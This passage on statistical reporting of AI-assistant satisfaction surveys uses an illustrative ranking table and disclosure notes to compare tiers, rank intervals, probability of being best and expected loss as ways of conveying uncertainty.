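| Tier | Assistant and version | Mean | Rated 5 | Rated 1 or 2 | Points behind Aster (95% interval) | Rank interval |
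|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aster 3.1 | 4.12 | 38% | 6% | | 1 to 3 |
| 1 | Birch 8 | 4.00 | 41% | 11% | 0.12 (−0.31 to 0.55) | 1 to 4 |
| 1 | Cedar 2.4 | 3.90 | 35% | 12% | 0.22 (−0.21 to 0.65) | 1 to 4 |
| 1 | Dogwood 5 | 3.64 | 27% | 17% | 0.48 (0.05 to 0.91) | 2 to 4 |
| 2 | Elm 1.9 | 3.10 | 14% | 32% | 1.02 (0.59 to 1.45) | 5 |

The notes under the table would give the details that AAPOR requires and a few that matter especially for AI:

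- Question: "How satisfied would you be with this answer if you had asked the question?" The scale ran from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied).
- Sample: 40 people rated every assistant on the same 20 prompts, in random order and with the names hidden.
- Recruitment: the raters were UK adults from an opt-in online panel who had used a chatbot in the past month. Each received £25.
- Prompts: the researchers drew them at random from 600 requests written by other members of the panel.
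- Exclusions: 3 of 43 people failed both attention checks. The researchers had set this rule in advance.
- Dates: the researchers collected the answers on 2 October 2026, using each assistant's default settings, and the ratings from 5 to 9 October.
- Sponsor: a consumer organisation with no funding from AI companies.
- Precision: the intervals allow for ten comparisons and for chance in the choice of raters and prompts. They assume that these raters and prompts are like random draws from the panel and its requests, and they don't cover differences between panel members and other users.
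- Other analyses: Birch leads on the share of answers rated 5, and also if three of the prompts are left out.

AAPOR's list doesn't include a product's version, but AI companies replace their models so often that a ranking without versions and dates soon becomes impossible to interpret. Publishing the anonymous ratings as well would let readers try a different score or exclusion rule.

### Should the report name one winner?

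One objection to reporting uncertainty in detail is that few people will read it. Readers want to know which assistant is best, and if the researchers don't tell them, somebody else will. This happened with WMT's 2025 results, which *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) summarised as a count of wins, with Google's Gemini 2.5 in first place. Dranch also co-wrote the official findings, so a lack of statistical knowledge doesn't explain the simplification. A count is easier to present, but it doesn't distinguish a clear win from a narrow one.

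The objection is partly right. Someone who has to pick an assistant today should pick Aster, because it has the highest score and nothing else distinguishes it from Birch. Researchers can say so without claiming that Aster is the best. They can also make the uncertainty harder to overlook. Arawjo's software prints a verdict in plain language, such as that a model is tied for best, and draws each interval as a band that fades towards its ends. It omits the usual dot at the mean, which can lead readers to see a single answer. Arawjo cites earlier experiments in which people drew better-calibrated conclusions from such plots than from bar charts with error bars.

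Tiers are the easiest remedy to understand, but they hide information. In the example, Aster and Dogwood share a tier even though Aster is significantly better, because Dogwood is not significantly different from Birch or Cedar. Another common rule puts every system that is not significantly worse than the leader in the top tier. That rule would move Dogwood to a lower tier, although the evidence that it is worse than Cedar is weak. Readers need to know which rule produced the tiers, and that systems in the same tier are not necessarily equally good.

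Tiers can also mislead readers when a survey can detect only large gaps. With ten raters and five prompts, a gap would have to exceed 0.94 points to be significant. If the scores stayed the same, all five assistants would share one tier under WMT's rule, and the company behind Elm could advertise that its assistant was in the top tier. A later survey with more raters might split the tier, and readers could wrongly conclude that the differences between the assistants had grown. Publishing the smallest gap that the survey could detect makes readers less likely to be misled in either case.

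The probability of being best shows readers which assistant leads and how uncertain that lead is. To calculate it, researchers draw thousands of plausible true scores for each assistant, centred on its observed score, and count how often each assistant scores highest. In the example, this gives Aster 74%, Birch 21%, Cedar 5%, and Dogwood and Elm close to 0%. HUMAINE's 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a probability of this kind.

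A figure of 74% sounds more convincing than it should. The calculation assumes that all true scores are equally plausible before the survey, so, like the bootstrap, it overstates the leader's chances when several systems are nearly tied. It also ignores how the ranking might change with a different panel, different prompts or a summary other than the mean. The probability depends on the survey's precision as well as the size of the lead. In a survey so large that the standard error of a gap was 0.01 points, a lead of 0.02 points would give the leader a 98% chance of being better than its rival, though no user would notice the difference.

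The expected loss fixes this last problem. It is the average number of points by which the chosen assistant falls short of the best one over the same draws. The expected loss is between 0.02 and 0.03 points for Aster and about 0.14 for Birch. This is more useful to a buyer than the 74%, because it shows that Aster is a safe choice even if it turns out not to be the best.

Researchers could instead list the assistants alphabetically with their scores. This suits a survey that finds no clear difference between any two assistants, such as Awan and colleagues' after correction. In the example, it would obscure the clearest finding, that people liked Elm least. Journalists can also easily sort the list by score, and the ranking they publish will probably have no intervals. A company could use the format to hide a bad result for its own product.

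For most small surveys, a plain verdict followed by rank intervals is best, because the first sentence is still accurate when quoted alone. Tiers work well when the gaps between groups are wide. Each system's probability of being best is worth adding for readers who have to choose one, as long as the expected loss appears next to it.
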